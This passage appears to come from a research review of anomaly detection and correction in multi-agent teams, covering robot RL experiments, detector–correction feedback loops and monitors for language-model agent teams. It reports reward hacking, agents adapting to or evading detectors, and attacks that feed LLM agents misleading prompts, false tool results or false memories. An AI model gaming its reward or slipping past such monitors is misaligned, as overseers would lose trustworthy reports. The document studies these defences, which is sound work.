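| Sumo | 33.0 | 33.3 | 15.9 | 36.6 |
| Run to Goal | 49.9 | 49.4 | 18.8 | 49.7 |
| QMIX team | 99.1 | 98.5 | 21.9 | 96.9 |
| COMA team | 95.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 94.2 |

The filter restored nearly all the lost wins and lowered the win rate by at most 0.6 percentage points when there was no attack. SHINE, a rival defence that retrains the policy, reached 98.6% with the QMIX team and 88.1% with the COMA team.

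Only the last two rows concern cooperative teams, and Yu and colleagues don't name the game or give the team size. The competitive games use continuous actions, but the drift formula needs a list of separate actions with a probability for each. The researchers leave continuous actions to future work and don't explain how they applied the formula to these games. Removing the density change rate lowered the protected win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 50.2% to 34.0%, but it is unclear from the algorithm how this rate, which is averaged over a run, could affect the override at a single step.

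The single-agent evidence comes from four Atari games. In Breakout, an attack cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the filter raised it to 518, which is higher than the score without an attack. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to "regularization effects", but the reference actions may simply be good moves in a predictable game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes earlier agents that achieved state-of-the-art Atari scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

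The filter adds little running time. Over 1,000 episodes in the single-agent games, it increased the total by 18%, from 13.75 to 16.22 minutes, after about 19 minutes of calibration. But the operator may need to recalibrate it whenever policies or opponents change, and it hasn't been tested against attackers that deliberately keep their drift low.

### Where the replacement action comes from

The reference action is the one the agent took most often at the same time step in clean runs, regardless of where the agent is now. When the stored sequence ends, the filter starts again from the beginning.

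Suppose robot 3 normally turns left into an aisle at step 40, but today it is three steps behind because it let another robot pass. Turning left at step 40 would send it into a shelf. The filter is most likely to intervene when something unusual has happened, which is also when the step number is least reliable for predicting the robot's position.

How much this matters depends on the environment. Ellis and colleagues' agents, which also chose actions by timestep, without observing the game, did well on several of the original SMAC maps but failed on SMACv2. BehaviorGuard replaces only some actions, so it wouldn't necessarily fail as badly, but a test on SMACv2 would be much more convincing than one in a game that always starts the same way.

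Reference actions that make sense for each robot can also fail when the whole team takes them at once. Suppose that in clean runs, three robots reach a crossing at step 40, and one drives through while the other two wait. If each robot is equally likely to go first, each waits in two-thirds of the runs, so waiting is the reference action for all three. If the filter then overrides all three, they all wait and none of them crosses.

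A safer replacement would depend on the current state. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) first searches a simulator for opponents' moves that make a policy fail. When an opponent later makes a similar move, it simulates alternatives from the current state and picks the action with the best predicted result. The policy's own action remains a candidate, so a false alarm needn't change anything. In a contest between two simulated humanoids, this raised the win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator and can't respond to harmful moves that the first search missed. In a team, the simulator would also have to predict what the teammates will do.

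Safety shields can also supply replacement actions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shields that replace an action not verified as safe with a fallback proven safe for the current state, and warns that this may force the agent into safe but inferior behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the guarantee requires the program to verify, in each state the agent encounters, that a backup policy can very probably return it to a region already known to be safe. Having a backup policy therefore does not by itself guarantee safety in a state the team has never encountered.

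For teams, *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites methods that split a central shield into one filter per agent. One method checks whether each agent can have its own set of allowed actions so that every combination is safe. At the crossing, the shield could let robot A drive or wait and require B and C to wait. Every combination would then avoid a collision, and A could still cross.

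### Replacing a suspicious message

If a robot's messages are wrong, its teammates can still let their own policies choose their actions and change only the input to those policies. Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025), in *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, tested this on three simulated drones that fly in a V formation and broadcast their positions.

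The filter classifies each message as trusted or distrusted, without keeping a running trust score for the sender. It learns what normal messages look like from 100 flights with perfect communication, then checks features such as how far the reported position has moved since the previous report and whether that movement fits the drone's speed. The Local Outlier Factor algorithm identifies reports in unusually sparse regions of these data. Trusted messages pass unchanged, and the filter replaces distrusted ones with an average of recent values.

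Detection was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that were correct). But the filter reduced the formation error by only 6.8% on average. The reduction was 9.5% for messages with added random noise, 6.8% for messages with an added constant error and 3.8% for repeated old messages.

The replacement may explain part of this gap. If a drone flies one metre per step and the filter averages its last five positions, the result lies three metres behind the drone. Projecting the recent trend forward would be exact in steady flight, but it did worse than averaging in the experiments. The drones may also depend little on the messages, since each knows its own position and the way to its place in the formation. The percentages compare filtered with unfiltered flights under corrupted communication, so they don't show how much of the damage the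 filter repaired.

### Giving a message less weight

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a method that reduces a suspicious message's influence without replacing the message. Nearby agents observe overlapping surroundings, so their messages should broadly agree. Each agent estimates the probability that a neighbour is truthful and multiplies that neighbour's contribution by this probability.

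Mitchell and colleagues tested six agents that had to cover a grid together, one of which was self-interested and had learned to send misleading messages. Without the message weights, the team covered 64% as much ground as a fully cooperative team, and with them it covered 92% as much. They attribute the remaining loss to the self-interested agent's own movements, which no message filter can correct. In a fully cooperative team, the weights reduced coverage only slightly, from 71.9% to 70.4% of the grid, whereas taking the median of the neighbours' messages reduced it to 50.9%.

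When the self-interested agent trained against the weights, the team still reached 80% of normal coverage. Turning the weights off against that same agent lowered coverage only from 56.5% to 52.6% of the grid. The weights seem to have helped mainly because training against them led the agent to send less damaging messages. The method does require training the cooperative policy on a special message format, so it isn't a pure add-on.

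These weights also ignore past messages, so a false message from a neighbour does not lower the weight of its next one. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) instead accumulates evidence about each sender, and a robot trusts a neighbour only while the aggregate is at or above zero. *Trust-MARL* (2025), a system for cars merging onto a motorway, uses an exponentially weighted average of whether a neighbour's past actions helped, but it builds trust into training.

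A running average has a delay much like the window's. If the new trust level is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 for a helpful action, a fully trusted robot's trust falls below 0.5 after seven unhelpful actions in a row. A robot with no trust needs seven helpful actions in a row to rise above 0.5. A repaired robot could therefore regain its teammates' trust without anyone resetting a flag, but an intruder could do the same by behaving well for a while.

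## How detection and correction can distort each other

A correction changes what the detector measures next, so one false alarm can make further alarms more likely, and a healthy robot could stay flagged indefinitely. The same kind of feedback can also hide a real fault.

No published system appears to flag individual agents, adjust both reward and replay sampling while the team learns, and measure the resulting feedback loop between detection and correction. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (2025) describes one of the closest systems, which is for teams of language models. When an agent's output differs too much from a prediction, a separate agent revises the output. The method changes neither rewards nor replay data, so evidence on the full loop has to come from studies of its parts.

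### A baseline that keeps moving

Non-stationarity makes detection during training hard even without correction. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tests a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) on a team of two agents, a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows the colour of the goal and sends a message. The listener observes the message and several coloured landmarks, and has to move to the right one. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance from the goal.

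After 20,000 of the 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed the task. In some runs they gave the landmarks new colours, so the two agents had to work out new messages. In others they moved the goal to the landmark farthest from the original one. The replay buffer could hold a million steps, the length of the whole run, so experience from before the change stayed available for training.

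PPR processes the total reward of each episode in three steps. It first averages the last eight totals to get *A*, then measures how sharply that average is changing:

*V* = ⅔ (*A* − previous *A*)² + ⅓ (previous *V*)

Finally, PPR compares the last ten values of *V* with a sample of slightly older ones, all from the last 25 episodes. For every level, it calculates the share of each group below that level, and raises an alarm if the two shares ever differ by more than about 0.92. If both groups contain ten values, the difference is always a multiple of 0.1, so it raises an alarm only when the groups don't overlap.

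Suppose a fault suddenly cuts the team's reward from 100 to 84 an episode. The average falls by 2 an episode for eight episodes, and *V* rises to nearly 4. Once the average levels off at 84, *V* shrinks by two-thirds every episode and is soon close to zero, although the fault is still there. If the same loss builds up evenly over 160 episodes, the average falls by only 0.1 an episode and *V* never exceeds 0.01. PPR can therefore detect a sudden change, but it doesn't keep signalling a lasting fault, and it would probably miss one that develops slowly.

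The researchers compared PPR with a version that skips the second step and another that uses the raw totals. They ran each test three times.

| Change | Detector | Runs detected | Average delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Alarms after the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | PPR | 3 of 3 | 261.7 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| | average only | 3 of 3 | 52.0 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
| | raw totals | 1 of 3 | 4,178 | 0.3 | 0 |
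| New goal | PPR | 3 of 3 | 250.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| | average only | 3 of 3 | 103.7 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| | raw totals | 1 of 3 | 18,424 | 0 | 0 |

The version that uses only the average has the shortest measured delays, but they are about what chance would produce. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the first one after the change would come about 67 episodes later on average.

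PPR's result is more convincing because it raised a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes and still detected the change after about 250. However, the delay was sensitive to PPR's settings. In the colour test, averaging over five episodes instead of eight increased it to 674 episodes, and averaging over ten increased it to 1,100. These figures come from the same three runs as the main result, so the chosen settings may suit those runs unusually well.

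PPR can't identify which agent is anomalous because both agents receive the same reward. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva leave correction to future work, but if a designer used PPR to trigger a reward penalty, the penalty could set off another alarm, because PPR detects sudden changes in reward.

Waiting for training to settle may not help either. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) found that deep Q-learning agents kept cycling through strategies during training in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A baseline recorded in one part of such a cycle could make normal behaviour in another part look anomalous. Removing exploration by the end of training made the agents settle, but a team that has stopped exploring is less likely to improve.

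The evidence for cooperative teams is less clear. The researchers conclude that three agents in Simple Spread, the landmark-covering task, formed a "quasi-cycle", in which random variation keeps policies circling. Their measure is close to 0 for policies that settle at a point and close to 1 for a regular cycle. It was 0.44 in Simple Spread, but also 0.44 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they conclude that the agents settled. The policies varied much more in Simple Spread, though.

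### How the loop can go wrong

A detector that measures reward can be misled by its own penalties. Suppose a healthy robot earns 5 points a round, and the detector flags any robot whose average over the last ten rounds is below 3. Robot 3 gets stuck behind a fallen box, its average drops to 2.8, and the detector flags it. From then on it loses 3 points a round. It soon gets free and works normally again, but its recorded reward is now 5 − 3 = 2, so its average stays below 3 and the flag never clears. (A potential-based penalty would mostly avoid this trap, because it takes nearly all the points once, when the flag goes up.)

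Replay sampling can cause a similar problem if the detector trains on the same draws as the policy. Suppose robot 3 serves an aisle with a dead end, so it rightly turns back in 10% of its steps, while the other three robots turn back in 2% of theirs. A detector trained equally on all four learns that robots turn back 4% of the time. If it flags robot 3 by mistake and the algorithm then draws robot 3's entries a quarter as often, that figure falls to 2.6%. The detector then treats turning back as even more unusual, so it is more likely to flag robot 3 again. The designer could restore the 4% by using full importance weights when training the detector, while still letting the policy learn from the uneven sample.

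Teammates also adapt to a flagged agent. If a supervisor program slows robot 3 to half speed, robots 2 and 4 may start overtaking it or using another aisle. An action predictor trained when robot 3 moved at full speed would assign those moves a low probability and flag robots 2 and 4 too. If the supervisor slows them as well, robot 1 has to adapt to three slow teammates. Sun and colleagues' boycott would mislead such a predictor in the same way, because it changes which apples the compliant agents take.

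Misattribution can keep this cycle going. In *MAADBench*, propagation most clearly made failures easier to detect when they occurred in the middle of a chain. A correction system could therefore start by correcting a teammate that was only reacting to others, and the other agents would then react to that correction.

Retraining the detector can make a fault look normal. Suppose a worn wheel slows robot 3 from 1.0 to 0.7 metres per second, and the detector flags any robot whose speed is more than 0.2 below the expected speed. To keep up with the team's progress, the designer retrains the detector every day, which moves the expected speed a tenth of the way towards the measured speed. After four days the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.197 and the flag clears, although the wheel is still worn. If the wear instead slows the robot by only 0.01 metres per second each day, the gap never exceeds 0.1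 and the detector never flags the robot.

Overriding a robot's actions can also hide a fault from the next version of the detector. Suppose a filter replaces robot 3's wrong turns and the log records only the corrected ones. The new detector then trains on data in which robot 3 always turns correctly, so it stops flagging the robot. The operator switches the filter off, and the robot starts making wrong turns again.

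Finally, if an agent's reward depends on the detector's score, learning favours whatever lowers that score, whether or not it helps with the task.

### A toy model

A simple equation can illustrate when such a loop settles. It isn't fitted to any experiment. Let *s* be a robot's anomaly score, and suppose that its behaviour alone would give it a score of 1. The correction then adds *g* points to the next score for every point of the current one:

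*s*(next) = 1 + *g* × *s*

If *s* starts at 1 and *g* is 0.5, the score rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. If *g* is 1.2, the score rises to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing. In a real system, the score or the penalty would probably reach a maximum, and the robot would stay at that maximum.

If a robot's behaviour warrants a score of 1, its score settles at 1/(1 − *g*) for any *g* between −1 and 1. A loop that settles can still do harm, because a detector that flags scores above 3 will wrongly flag this robot whenever *g* is more than two-thirds. With *g* = 0.9, the robot's score settles at 10.

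A correction that works as intended has a negative *g*, since a high score leads to better behaviour and a lower score next time. With *g* = −0.5, the score settles at 0.67. But if the correction is too strong, say *g* = −1.2, the next four scores are −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59. The robot alternates between too much and too little correction, in increasingly large swings.

The model leaves out delays, random variation and teammates. In practice, *g* would also change from one situation to another, so a system that is stable in open aisles might be unstable in a crowded one.

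### When retraining converges

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced it in 2020. Suppose a designer deploys a model with parameters θ, and the world responds by producing data with the distribution *D*(θ). The designer then retrains on those data:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average loss on data from *D*(θ)

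A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. When ε is small, behaviour responds only weakly to the model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive. With more curvature, a given shift in the data moves the best model less. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the improvement from each retraining must outweigh the shift in the data caused by deploying the new model.

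The toy model is a special case. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which the data always equal 1 + εθ. When β equals γ, exact retraining gives θ(next) = 1 + εθ, so ε corresponds to *g*. At ε = 1, the parameter grows by 1 with each retraining and no stable model exists.

Deep multi-agent learning doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature in its parameters. A team's data also depend on more than the latest detector, because the replay buffer contains older experience and the teammates are still learning. The constants would be hard to estimate too, since nobody knows in advance how strongly a robot's behaviour will respond to a new detector.

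A flag with a hard threshold can also break the assumption that a tiny change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example from public schools in Wisconsin. Students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off receive extra help, and actual graduation rates jump at that cut-off.

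They also repeat an example in which retraining never settles. In warehouse terms, the system corrects robot 3 if the detector's predicted chance of misbehaviour is above ½. The robot behaves well if corrected and misbehaves otherwise. If the detector predicts 0, the robot misbehaves, so the retrained detector predicts 1. The system then corrects the robot and it behaves well, so the next detector predicts 0, and the cycle repeats.

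Retraining on all past rounds instead of only the latest would give predictions of 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which approach ½. But the robot would still alternate between good and bad behaviour, because the predictions keep crossing the threshold.

When the assumptions fail, retraining may still converge, but it is no longer guaranteed to, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without the usual curvature condition, under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo need no assumption about the response. They show that choosing at random among all the models produced during training gives a stable mixture if the learning algorithm has low regret, meaning that its average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Their result covers several learners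 and data that depend on past models, but a deep network trained in the usual way has no general guarantee of low regret.

A stable detector can also miss faults. One that has adjusted to robot 3's worn wheel predicts the robot's speed very well, and retraining would leave it unchanged. It is perfectly stable by this definition, but it no longer detects the fault.

### Trust learned from the agent's own training

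*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-agent system that comes closest to a working loop between detection and correction. Its Monitor measures how steadily the agent's policy changes over its last 50 updates. Every 1,000 steps, the Trust Estimator sorts these measurements into two clusters and treats one as stable. An experience's trust is the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster, and the Regulator multiplies the policy update from that experience by its trust. The update then changes the policy that the Monitor measures next.

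The researchers trained a simulated running robot with PPO and replaced 30% of the rewards with random values. The trust weights raised the average return over five runs from 804.6 to 854.4. This 6% gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 137 without the weights and 103 with them. The worst return rose much more, from 383.1 to 633.5, although the minimum of five runs is a noisy statistic. When the researchers corrupted rewards only in certain states, the weights raised the average return from 1,054.0 to 1,914.3.

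In another test, the researchers reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust scores fell during that period and recovered afterwards without anyone resetting them. During random corruption in the middle of training, they levelled off at a lower value above zero. These results are encouraging for corrections that reduce an experience's weight gradually, because some of the evidence needed to reverse a mistake keeps coming in.

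Zhang and colleagues report that training was unstable when they applied the weights to both the policy and the value estimates, and most stable when they applied them only to the policy. They don't give figures for the unstable version, but the result is still a useful warning for a designer who plans to adjust reward and replay sampling together.

These experiments apply only partly to multi-agent teams. The system evaluates experiences rather than identifying a bad agent, and no teammates adapt to its corrections. The researchers also set the corruption in advance, so it didn't respond to the trust scores, whereas a teammate's behaviour might.

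The paper also reports an image classifier experiment in which wrong labels in the first 30% of training left a lasting drop in the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty separated the wrongly labelled period from the rest with an AUC of 0.81. But a classifier normally becomes less uncertain as it trains, and the wrong labels always came first, so the AUC may partly reflect the difference between early and late steps. Mittag and colleagues found the same problem in their spacecraft benchmark.

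### Repairs that earn rewards

Automatic repair can teach an agent to rely on it. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to fix software bugs over many steps. At each step, the model wrote a command for a surrounding program, called a harness, to run. If the command was invalid, the harness returned a hint and let the model continue. If the model eventually fixed the bug, the learning algorithm rewarded the whole sequence, including the invalid steps.

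The researchers trained the model on the same 160 tasks for many epochs (passes through the set) to test whether it could learn the tasks and keep solving them. With the original setup, the success rate climbed to about 70% and then collapsed by epoch 11. They then gave no reward to any attempt that contained an invalid command. The success rate plateaued at 74.5% but began to collapse at epoch 42, and the model's output again had formatting problems.

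The remaining gap was in the parser, the program that turns the model's text into a command. It silently repaired some malformed text before the validity check, so the check missed those errors. Six of the 13 kinds of malformed output that the researchers tried still passed the check. When they also checked the raw text, training no longer collapsed. The success rate stayed around 80% and peaked at 87.3%.

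Further fixes to the training system raised it to 95.8% late in training. Those fixes weren't enough by themselves, since the two setups without the raw-text check still collapsed even with them. The comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of rewarding invalid steps, because the stricter rule also ended attempts early for other reasons, such as duplicate commands.

*Arctic-SWE* involves one model and no learned detector, but it directly shows how a correction can hide a fault from the learning process. A robot team could have the same problem. If a filter turns robot 3 away from a shelf and the team then earns 5 points, a learning algorithm that credits robot 3's original choice will encourage it to steer at the shelf. A safer log would contain both the action the robot chose and the one the filter carried out.

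### Drift and false positives in practice

Detectors of reward hacking have a related problem with false positives. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the designer intended. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on 15 environments and five learning algorithms. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking, but only 78.4% of their flags were correct, even though hacking was common, at 21.3% of the episodes.

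A combination of countermeasures, including changes to the reward, cut hacking by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers warn that results would be worse in real use because behaviour drifts, false positives are harmful and agents adapt to detectors. They estimate that safety-critical users might accept only a 30–40% reduction in hacking to avoid losing performance. They don't measure these problems, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit a feedback loop between detection and correction would remove.

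The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers counted hacking after the countermeasures. If they used the same detectors, some of the reduction could reflect hacking that had become harder to detect. In three simulated applications, hacking fell from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%. This reduction of about three-quarters is hard to reconcile with the claim that the countermeasures cut hacking by at most 54.6%.

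Some of the detectors learned their baseline for normal behavior from the start of training. Most hacking appeared later, between episodes 200 and 800, so an early baseline makes sense for detecting it, but not for detecting an agent that was lazy from the start.

### Possible remedies

A designer can keep a frozen copy of the detector, trained before any correction began, and run it alongside the version that gets retrained. If the current detector classifies robot 3 as normal and the frozen one flags it, a person should check the robot. The frozen copy would have detected the worn wheel. It would also raise more false alarms as the team learned better routes, so its alarms are more useful for prompting inspections than for triggering automatic penalties. Fixed baselines are common, as in Kazari and colleagues' detectors, but none of these studies tested one as a protection against the loop.

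Scores should leave out any reward that the correction has changed. The training program can store the original and adjusted rewards separately and give the detector only the original. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar detector. It examines training records with a reward bonus and individual judges' scores removed, and it raises alerts but doesn't correct the model. The raw-text check in *Arctic-SWE* applies a similar principle to actions and is the best-tested remedy of this kind. Neither approach prevents indirect effects, since a penalty can still change what a robot does and therefore the reward it receives.

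Correcting more slowly than the detector updates can stabilize some feedback loops but only slows others. Suppose the score in the toy model moves only halfway to its new value each round. With *g* = −1.2, the growing swings disappear and the score settles at about 0.45. With *g* = 1.2, the score still grows without limit, but its distance from the balance point increases by 10% a round instead of 20%, which gives people more time to notice the runaway loop.

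Zhang and colleagues varied how often their system updated its trust scores. They report that very frequent updates made the scores noisy and the corrections unstable, very infrequent updates made the system slow to respond, and an interval in between worked best. They give no numbers, and the best interval would probably depend on how fast the teammates learn.

Separate thresholds for flagging and release can stop a flag from repeatedly switching on and off. If the detector flags a robot when its score exceeds 3 and releases it below 2, a score that varies between 2.8 and 3.2 produces one flag instead of many. This could also have helped with Wenger and colleagues' aggressive antagonist, which lost its flag after some normal movements. But the flag would still switch on and off for a robot that behaves perfectly under correction and badly without it, because its score would cross both thresholds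 each time. A healthy robot would also be harder to release if the penalty itself was keeping its score high. No experiment discussed here tests separate thresholds in a learning team.

The designer could get cleaner evidence by switching off all corrections in a random 5% of episodes and retraining the detector only on those episodes. In 1,000 episodes, that would give 50 in which no penalty or override had directly changed the data. These control episodes must be chosen at random, because switching off corrections only when the team was doing well would produce a misleading sample. This remedy also appears untested in multi-agent teams, and in a real warehouse it could mean letting a faulty robot hit a shelf.

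Control episodes also can't measure the lasting effects of earlier penalties. If robot 3 learned to avoid the dead-end aisle because of last week's penalties, it will still avoid the aisle in an episode without them. Measuring that effect requires a separate team that has never been corrected.

### An experiment that would measure the loop

Researchers could start with a simulated team of eight robots that are still learning, where they know which robot is faulty and when. They would train several groups of these teams, including one that receives no corrections and one in which the detector's flags change the reward, the replay sampling or both.

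Another group would receive corrections copied from the runs with a working detector, at the same times and for the same robots, whatever their current scores. The corrections could still affect later scores, but those scores couldn't affect later corrections, which would break the feedback loop. If this group had far fewer false positives than the runs with a working detector, the feedback would be the likely reason.

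The researchers could also estimate the equivalent of *g* directly. They would save a team mid-training and continue it twice with the same random numbers, forcing a single false flag on a healthy robot in one continuation. If that flag led to an average of 0.5 extra flags in the next 100 episodes and 0.25 in the 100 after that, the loop would resemble the toy model with *g* = 0.5. If the number of extra flags kept growing, the loop would be unstable. Counting the flags on teammates separately would show whether the problem had spread.

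The main measure of success should be the team's original reward, before any penalties or bonuses. The researchers would also need each detector's hit rate and false positive rate over time, and the number of episodes a robot stayed flagged after its repair. Running a frozen detector that triggers no corrections alongside the retrained one would show whether the retrained one had begun to classify the fault as normal.

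Three runs per condition would be too few. In the test where the goal moved, PPR's delay averaged 251 episodes with a standard deviation of 196, which gives a standard error of about 113 with three runs. Twenty runs with the same spread would reduce it to about 44. The experiment should also include a team with no faults, because every flag in that team is a false positive and any lasting penalty must come from the system itself.

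## The same problem in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. A program describes the situation to the model in text, the model replies, and the program passes the reply to other agents or runs any commands in it (tool calls). The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of possible tokens with probabilities. A detector can use these probabilities to score the model's choices, much as action predictors score a robot's actions.

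Most teams of language-model agents never learn together. Developers give each already trained model a prompt, which is written instructions describing its role. The team has no reward to adjust and no replay buffer to sample from, so corrections have to act on the agents' messages, actions or internal state while the team is running. Anomalies are also harder to notice, because a wrong sum looks much like a right one, whereas a robot that turns back in an empty aisle looks odd.

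### Mistakes in an escape room

*MAADBench* tests detectors on a team of prompted language-model agents, with no reinforcement learning. The agents play a text-based escape room in the roles of observer, clue solver, item manager and, in the hardest rooms, planner. In one room, a note contains two short computer programs whose result is the number of degrees to add to a thermometer reading. The observer must pick out the real note and the working thermometer from fakes, the clue solver works out the result, and the item manager adds it to the reading.

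The fake objects and long calculations lead the models to make mistakes without anyone injecting faults. The program that generates each room also has the right answer to every step, and it labels a step anomalous if the agent's answer differs. No human has to judge the steps, so researchers can generate new rooms and collect new mistakes whenever new models come out. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 48% of the rooms, while GPT-4.1 solved 17%. In the data used to compare detectors, about 20% of the 17,180 steps were anomalous.

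These labels don't always identify the agent at fault. If the solver gets 15 instead of 16 and the item manager correctly adds 15, the final reading is wrong, so both steps count as anomalous. The benchmark separately records the item manager's step as a propagated error, but a detector still gets credit for flagging an agent that did its job correctly.

The researchers compared 25 detectors in four settings, which differ in the labels available for training. The table lists the best detector in each setting and the detectors that did not significantly beat random flagging.

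| Labels available | Best detector (AUC) | No better than random (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4 E4B, a language model used as a judge (0.596) | nearest neighbours (0.488), Local Outlier Factor (0.378) |
| Normal steps only | DOMINANT, which models the agents as a graph (0.702) | autoencoder (0.511), TAM (0.423), BlindGuard (0.415) |
| 5% of the anomalies | DeepSAD, a neural network (0.803) | GGAD (0.516) |
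| All steps | XGBoost, a collection of decision trees (0.878) | none |

TAM and GGAD are general methods for finding anomalies in graphs, while BlindGuard is specifically for teams of language models. G-Safeguard, another detector for such teams, did much better, with an AUC of 0.834 with all the labels and 0.797 with few. The researchers conclude that designing for multi-agent systems matters, but their scores only weakly support this, since XGBoost, a general-purpose method, beat G-Safeguard, and BlindGuard did worse than chance.

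Even the best detector would raise many false alarms. The researchers set each threshold using the true number of anomalies in the test data, and about 59% of XGBoost's flags were correct. The supervised scores may also be too high. The researchers split individual steps at random between training and testing, and the input for each step includes the text of earlier steps in the same run. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising runs from its training data.

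Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51 across methods. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock another, and a bad first choice may look sensible until the team gets stuck three moves later.

### Measuring what happens inside the model

The agents in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) are also prompted models that work in a team, without reinforcement learning. The paper's detector, AcMAS, looks for anomalies in the models' activations instead of their text. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes from the text so far. AcMAS takes the last layer's activation at the final token of each reply.

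To learn what is normal, AcMAS collects activations from runs without attacks, scales each one to length 1, and averages them. The average is the prototype μ. For a new activation *h*, the detector calculates

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, μ)

The cosine is 1 when *h* and μ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent when the distance exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. The researchers chose this threshold using labelled attacks, so the method needs some examples of attacks even though building the prototype doesn't.

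When the agents work in rounds, AcMAS also updates the prototype:

new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × average activation of the agents judged normal in the last round

After five rounds, the original prototype makes up only 17% of the current one. This lets the baseline follow the team's work, but any attacker the detector misses also becomes part of the baseline. In one test, switching off the updates lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87. But when agents work at their own pace, AcMAS keeps the prototype fixed, and it still scored 0.93 on the same dataset. It is unclear why updates mattered so much more in the first case.

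The researchers attacked up to 40% of the agents with misleading prompts, false tool results or false memories. AcMAS had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95, with false positive rates of 4 to 7%. BlindGuard reached an AUC of about 0.8 on the same attacks when the agents worked in rounds, roughly twice its score in the escape rooms. Its designers meant it to find attacked agents, so it may be poorly suited to finding agents that make mistakes without being attacked.

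AcMAS may partly be detecting differences between prompts. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the compromised agent's prompt includes instructions to answer from the supplied context and convince the others, while a normal agent's prompt doesn't. These instructions could change the activation even if the context were true. A fairer test would give some normal agents the same instructions with truthful context, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

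A change of task can also make every normal agent look anomalous. With a prototype built from 100 runs on common-sense questions, AcMAS had a false positive rate of 100% on tasks that used tools. Adding 100 normal runs from the new task made no difference, but adding 200 cut the rate to 16%, and 300 cut it to 7%. (Xu and colleagues suggest that discarding the old prototype and starting over would take only 50 to 100 runs.) The researchers supplied the added runs and knew that they were normal. The automatic update could not have fixed the problem, because if AcMAS flags every agent, it has no activations classed as normal to average.

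AcMAS corrects a flagged agent by moving its activation towards the prototype and having it write its reply again:

corrected *h* = *h* + λ(μ − *h*)

The strength λ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at a distance of 0.35, so an agent at 0.235 moves halfway. On school maths problems, the team of agents got 82.8% of the answers right without an attack and 9.0% under attack. The correction raised the score under attack to 81.3%, while G-Safeguard, which removes flagged agents, reached 63.9%.

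That recovery is surprisingly complete. When λ is 1, the corrected activation is the prototype itself, which is the same for every question. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the agent can get the right answer from an activation that contains nothing about the current problem. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

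### Restarting a confused team

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) built a monitor that needs only the probabilities of the words an agent writes. They tested it on teams of prompted models, again without reinforcement learning. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old.

In the main game, one agent has a description of a culprit and another has descriptions of ten suspects. The first agent asks questions and can accuse a suspect at any time. An accusation ends the game, so a hasty one can make both agents lose.

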